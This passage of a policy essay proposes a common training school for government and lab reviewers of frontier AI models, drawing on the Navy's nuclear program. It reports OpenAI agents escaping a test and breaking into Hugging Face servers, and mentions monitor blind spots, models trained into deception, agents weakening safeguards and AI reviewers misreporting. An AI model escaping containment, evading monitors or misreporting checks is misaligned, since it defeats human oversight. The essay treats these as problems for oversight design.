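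In the school's version, each student might receive a customer-service model, a description of its proposed use, and a file of evidence from its supposed maker. The model might approve refunds it shouldn't whenever a customer mentions a lawyer. The file might contain test questions that also appeared in the training data, or a survey in which someone had counted a missing reply as a "no." Over several weeks the student would run tests, write the safety argument and defend it before examiners. Reviewing a model from documents alone is also realistic practice, since Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

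The project could borrow the logic of the stuck rod, by requiring that the argument still hold if its best piece of evidence turns out to be worthless. Suppose the student relies on three checks for serious faults. The teachers have already tried each check on many planted faults, and found that the first misses 10%, the second 20% and the third 30%. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a fault gets past all three is:

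0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6%

With a limit of 2%, the argument seems to pass. But without the first check, the chance is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so it fails. Adding a fourth check that misses 30% would lower this to 1.8%, and the argument would pass. The student would also have to show that the checks are independent, which they might not be if they all used the same test questions.

This requirement would have been useful. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by that month, meaning its models scored too well for the tests to show much. Anyone who had relied mainly on those tests would have had to rebuild their argument.

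To pass, a student might have to find every planted fault that could cause serious harm and three-quarters of the minor ones, meet the 2% limit with the best check removed, and claim no more than the evidence supports. The examination should also include sound models, because a student who refused every release would be useless as a reviewer. For instance, each student could judge ten short files, five of them sound, and need nine correct verdicts. A student who refused every file would get five right, and one who tossed a coin would pass about 1% of the time.

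All these numbers are starting points, and the school would have to adjust them after trying the project on experienced reviewers. Two examiners should mark each argument separately. They will probably agree on whether a student found the refund fault, but may well disagree on whether the evidence for release was strong enough. If they often disagree, the school can still teach that part of the subject, but should not fail anyone on it.

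## Could such a school give several AI laboratories common safety standards?

A shared school could help several AI laboratories work to the same safety standards, but only if somebody in government had the power to set those standards and reject work that fell short. Nobody clearly has that power today. The school would also need several years to train enough people, while AI methods can change within months. None of the main proposals for a joint AI project seems to include such a school, so the case for one rests on the Navy's experience and on problems that the proposals leave unsolved.

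### The proposals

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes a national project in which AI companies would build the models in a public-private partnership with the US government, probably under the Department of Energy. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Gladstone consulted doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because the technology moves too fast. Officials would supervise most of the work from a distance but closely monitor security, control of the models and the chain of command. In Krahn's terms, this is roughly technical direction for safety and management oversight for everything else.

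In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She takes no position on whether the government should start one, but if it does, she wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or stop each new model. The government might not need to buy the companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept certain defense contracts, although it is uncertain whether that power would cover such a project.

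The most concrete international plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note whose author calls the idea tentative. It proposes a treaty organization modeled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The organization would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Decisions such as when to deploy a model would need two-thirds of the votes.

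Others want looser partnerships. In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a recent political science graduate, proposes an industry-led consortium that would fund shared research, including work on evaluation standards, but not sell AGI itself. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion article, takes the American COVID-19 vaccine program as its model. Some reject partnership altogether. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control.

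In November 2025, the United States started a smaller program, the Genesis Mission, which puts the Department of Energy in charge of a research platform that combines federal supercomputers and data. Szewczyk and Mechling (2025), two lawyers, expect private companies to take part. According to VentureBeat, the department has to write standard agreements on sharing models and owning the results. Such an agreement could require a company's staff to take a safety course. But the mission is meant to speed up science, and Pham notes that it has no way to bring in the companies' large-scale AI development.

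A full project is far from certain. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 study, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a US-led project would build the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system would first appear in the United States by 2035. Their average answer was 34%, including 14% for a consortium of laboratories and 9% for a single contractor. These two arrangements, which somewhat resemble Naval Reactors, make up about two-thirds of the 34%. The participants were very unsure, with an average range of 11% to 61%, and they answered before the government began intervening in model releases in 2026.

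Writers on AI sometimes invoke Rickover, but for other purposes. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* argues that the Navy should put one technically trained leader in charge of its AI weapons program, including training. Hermann (2026), in *Nuclear-powered compute demands one standard, one accountable office and one national mission*, describes a company chief's "Rickover Plan" for AI, which is about investment in computing and energy. Yang, in *Rickover's Lessons*, discusses at length how Rickover trained people, but as a lesson for industrial policy.

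Research on AI governance usually looks to other parts of nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. The well-known proposals she mentions, such as an international inspection agency and a new Manhattan Project, are mainly about who should control the technology. Their proponents may have thought that how to train the people who check the work was a detail to settle later.

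### What a school would add

The workload of Hastings-Woodhouse's board shows why a joint project would need trained staff. A laboratory would have to give the board a written safety argument before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. If three laboratories each took four models a year through all four checks, the board would receive 48 arguments a year, or about one a week. A few board members could not rerun the tests and question the engineers for every argument, so they would need people like the headquarters engineers at Naval Reactors.

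According to some former officials, the US government has few people qualified to review AI models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told PYMNTS that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed for this work, and he called the resulting approval system "almost vibes-based." A school would help with this shortage more directly than with any other problem, since officials must understand a test to tell when a laboratory has made it too easy.

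Common training would also give the laboratories and the government one vocabulary for dangers that AI companies currently define differently. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing development, since its companies would no longer fear that a less careful rival would overtake them. But people can interpret the same threshold differently. At a school, engineers from each laboratory could judge the same practice files, find where they disagree, and ask for a clearer rule before a real decision depends on it.

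Engineers most need to know the reasons for a rule when they face a new case. Suppose the project forbids them to train away a dangerous behavior until they know its cause. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such quick fixes can make matters worse, for example by teaching a model to deceive. An engineer who knows only the rule might leave the model unchanged but add a filter that blocks the bad outputs. An engineer who knows the reason would see that the filter, like the training, can hide the evidence without removing the cause.

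The last benefit is trust. Gladstone heard repeatedly that some AI companies carefully filter what they tell the government, and it wanted officials to be able to talk directly to the researchers. People who have spent six months in class together are more likely to call each other. Hatz describes similar findings about nuclear safety cooperation between countries, where more complex technology required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information when it explained its methods.

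Trust can also go too far. According to Yang, Rickover told one of his representatives not to have dinner with the contractor's people or even let their dogs become friends. An AI school would have to leave reviewers comfortable calling a former classmate but still willing to reject that classmate's work.

### Nobody can approve the designs yet

The US government can already delay or block a model's release. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models away from the public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

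The rules behind these decisions are unclear. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before developers give them to trusted partners. By October the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that the public did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models they cover, with no outside experts to catch errors.

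Even a clear version of this system would be much weaker than the Navy's. Naval Reactors approves a valve before anyone installs it. An AI company chooses its training data, its methods and its models' permissions long before release, and a model can do harm while only the company is using it. The government may also lack the legal power to require approval. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need either a new law or an existing power that the June order does not invoke.

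In a joint project, much of the authority could come from the contract. Rickover could refuse a contractor's design because he was the customer, and a contract could likewise let government engineers reject a laboratory's plan for training a model. Congress may also act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework, mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

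The contract is the better answer, but it covers only work that the project pays for. Under Gladstone's plan, private investors would still fund much of the development, so the government would have less control than Rickover did. If the school opened before anyone had the power to say no, its graduates could advise but not give orders, like the Army Reactors office before the SL-1 accident.

### The companies are rivals

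Unlike Bettis and Knolls, AI companies sell similar products to the same customers and have good reason to hide their methods. They may also fear that taking precautions would put them behind their competitors. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the government that developers who spent enough to keep out top Chinese state hackers would risk falling behind, and it wanted the government to help with the cost (IFP, 2025). A company under that pressure might send its weaker engineers to a shared school, or tell its best ones to reveal nothing.

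Rival companies have shared training and research before. Yang notes that Westinghouse, General Electric, electric utilities and private shipyards all sent students to the Oak Ridge school. In the late 1980s, 14 American semiconductor firms joined SEMATECH, a research consortium, to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. According to Pham, the firms and the Defense Department each paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the firms chose the research. SEMATECH could not sell semiconductors, so it did not compete with its members.

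The companies would not have to share everything. An engineer can explain why a test missed a dangerous behavior without explaining how the company made its model capable. Some failures will reveal more about a company's methods than others, but examples of faulty tests and misleading safety arguments would probably be the most useful teaching material and the easiest to share.

A joint project could also reduce the rivalry itself. Forethought wants member countries to forbid very large training runs outside the project unless the project approves them. Gladstone would instead offer private investors a share of the profits to keep them interested, which would restore some of the pressure to hurry that the Navy's fixed fees removed.

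### Methods change faster than a syllabus

Unlike the Bettis course, an AI course might be out of date before its first class finished. The government was still limiting access to GPT-5.6 in early July 2026, and by September OpenAI had a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A class that began a six-month course in July would have been less than halfway through it by then.

The school could respond by focusing on lasting skills, such as judging whether a test supports a claim, and by bringing graduates back for short courses on new methods. This would help, but a reviewer with sound general skills could still miss a danger that only someone who knew the latest models would expect.

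The project could address this problem more fully by waiting for its reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that full safety arguments for much more advanced models are not yet possible, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause at times. It could use a pause to update the course and retrain its staff. But many supporters want a joint project because they fear losing a race with China. Gladstone calls a substantial lead the project's top priority, and leaders who share that view may not wait months for a class to graduate.

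### Shared mistakes and open disagreement

In the earlier example, four reviewers with the same training let about 5.2% of errors through, nearly all because of one shared blind spot. Now suppose that a reviewer with different training replaces one of the four and catches four out of five errors of every kind:

errors missed = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 1.2%

One reviewer who never attended the school catches more than three-quarters of the errors that would otherwise be missed, so a joint project should keep some of these reviewers, even if they are harder to work with. The school could also teach competing methods. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to give each approach to safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will work. Each team could send a lecturer to the school.

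Outsiders help only if people listen to them and insiders feel free to agree with them. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard this can be. In October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

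OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious incident. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. They also feared that the company's statements about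 the firings had made other staff less willing to disagree openly.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Students at a common school would do much of what Korbak and Balesni were doing, because they would spend months discussing their employers' safety problems with outsiders and competitors. If OpenAI is right, even experienced researchers can break the rules on sensitive information. If the researchers are right, an employer can punish people for work it asked them to do. The project would need written rules on what students may share, and someone other than the employer should decide whether a student has broken them.

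Hastings-Woodhouse suggests handling technical objections through a process based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review the objection and try to resolve it. The objector can stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and can appeal. She would open the process to contractors' employees as well as officials, and strengthen legal protection for whistleblowers. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, even where agencies forbid retaliation. A school could teach people how to object well, but they would still need legal protection when they went back to work.

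### Pay and the number of people

AI companies pay far more than the government, so a public school might end up training their staff. The Navy requires its officers to serve for several years. A civilian agency could ask graduates to repay the cost of the course if they left early, but a company that wanted to hire them would readily cover that cost.

FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a better solution. The Commerce Department would sponsor a research center that an outside organization runs for the public. Its staff would not be civil servants, so it could offer more competitive salaries. Government officials would still have to make the final decisions, or the government would be relying on another contractor's judgment. Graduates who left for a company would take the common standards with them, which would partly make up for losing them.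 But reviewers who hope to work for a company may be reluctant to reject its models.

The numbers show how much depends on keeping people. At the naval ratio of one headquarters engineer to about 18.3 laboratory employees, an AI project with 6,000 laboratory staff would need:

6,000 / 18.3 ≈ 330 government engineers

Assume that the school teaches two classes of 40 a year, which is probably more than Bettis does. Training them all would take:

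330 / 80 ≈ 4.1 years

This assumes that nobody leaves. If one in five left each year, the staff would number only about 236 after four years and would reach 330 after eight. If one in four left each year, it would level off at 320.

Four years is a long time in AI. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the doubled pace that METR measured, they would make as much progress before the last graduates started work as they would have made in eight years at the earlier pace. Larger classes would help only a little. Oak Ridge produced about 100 graduates a year, according to Yang, and at that rate training 330 people would take more than three years.

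However, the project might not need 330 people at first. Naval Reactors approves almost every design detail, while Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge a model only at certain points. If four people reviewed each of the 48 safety arguments in the earlier example, each member of a first class of 40 would handle about five a year. The project could have them ready in six months if it recruited experienced engineers, as Rickover did in his first years. They could examine the most important decisions, though not everyday engineering.

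### Students from several countries

A multinational class would give more governments people who could judge the work, but it would also spread sensitive knowledge. Forethought acknowledges that involving more countries could make information harder to protect. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, according to one of the works in Hatz's review. A student could do damage without stealing an AI model, because knowing which behaviors a monitoring system tends to miss could help someone evade it.

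The school could teach every student statistics, accident investigation and safety arguments, which involve little secret information. Only students with the right clearance would study the weaknesses of particular models and monitors. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive information with the United States, so their students would be the easiest to admit. Forethought's other four founders would need new arrangements. Conner's article also raises the question of whether the US framework even allows companies to share their models with foreign governments.

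Splitting the course would protect secrets but remove some of the common training. A Japanese reviewer who could not study a monitor's weaknesses would have to trust an American colleague's opinion of it when the two needed to agree on whether a model was safe.

The United States could presumably set the school's syllabus with its 52% of the votes, since Forethought does not list training among the major decisions that need two-thirds. This would avoid years of negotiation, but the other members might regard the result as an American standard. They would be more likely to accept it if they supplied some of the teachers and examiners.

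### When AI does the engineering

AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. Training human engineers would therefore affect less of the work than it did at Bettis when people did every calculation. An engineer may know why a safeguard exists but never see that an AI agent has made a change that weakens it.

The headquarters engineers at Naval Reactors approved designs that other people had drawn, so they had to know enough to question those people. Somebody still has to question the design when the designer is a machine. If fewer people make the important decisions, training all of them also becomes easier. Once the school has written down its rules and the reasons for them, the laboratories can put them into their AI agents' instructions and automatic checks, which is much faster than sending thousands of people to class. The agents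 may still not follow the rules, so the reviewers would have to test whether they do.

The amount of work is a harder problem. If AI let each engineer propose five times as many changes, the project would need about 1,650 government reviewers instead of 330 to examine them at the naval rate. In practice, it would have to use AI for much of the checking. But if the reviewers used the same model as the laboratories, both might make the same mistakes, just as people trained at one school might.

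Students should learn to supervise AI reviewers as well as to review. In one exercise, an AI assistant could check a safety argument and give a confident report that misses a serious fault. A student who signed the report without checking it would fail. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar principle for the whole project. The board would limit what AI systems may do in research, and oversight would have to increase as they sped up the research.

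### Three possible designs

A project could train only government staff, train everyone together, or accredit training that each company runs itself. The table is again based on 6,000 laboratory staff, 330 government engineers and 80 places a year.

| Design | Nearest precedent | People it would reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One school for government staff | Bettis | 330 in about 4 years | Laboratory staff learn the standards mostly from rejected work |
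| One school for everyone | Oak Ridge | 6,330 in about 79 years | Much too slow |
| Accredited company training | US nuclear power plants | All 6,000 within a few years, if the companies cooperate | The companies may teach the same rules differently |

A school for government staff is the easiest to start, because the government can decide who attends and rival laboratories need to cooperate only on lecturers and teaching material. It also depends on authority more than the other designs do, because its graduates influence the laboratories only by accepting or rejecting their work.

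Teaching everyone together would do the most to build trust and a common vocabulary, but the full course could never reach a whole laboratory. A shorter course could reach the people who matter most, those who write or approve safety arguments. If they made up one in ten laboratory employees, there would be 600 of them. Ten five-week classes of 40 could train 400 in a year, and all 600 could be trained in eighteen months. Five weeks would not make anyone an expert, but these people would already know the technology and would mainly need to learn the project's standards.

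Accreditation could reach everyone else. As in commercial nuclear power, each company would keep its own teachers, and outsiders would check the results. RAND's work on AI security describes three arrangements that could penalize failure: government-enforced standards, a program that authorizes companies to supply the government, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A joint project could use something like the second by making accreditation a condition of its contracts.

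The nuclear industry had dozens of utilities, so it could find evaluators who worked for neither the plant's owner nor a direct competitor. The leading AI companies are few and compete with one another, so government engineers would probably have to lead the evaluation visits, and they would need training first. This is a good reason to begin with the school for government staff, then add a short joint course, and accredit the companies' own programs once there are enough graduates to inspect them.

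Any accreditor would also need a believable threat to suspend a laboratory that failed accreditation. If the project had three laboratories, suspending one could stop a third of the work, and that laboratory's managers would expect the government to back down. Rickover could threaten to move a project from Knolls to Bettis because Bettis could take it over. An AI project would likewise need another laboratory that could continue the suspended one's work.
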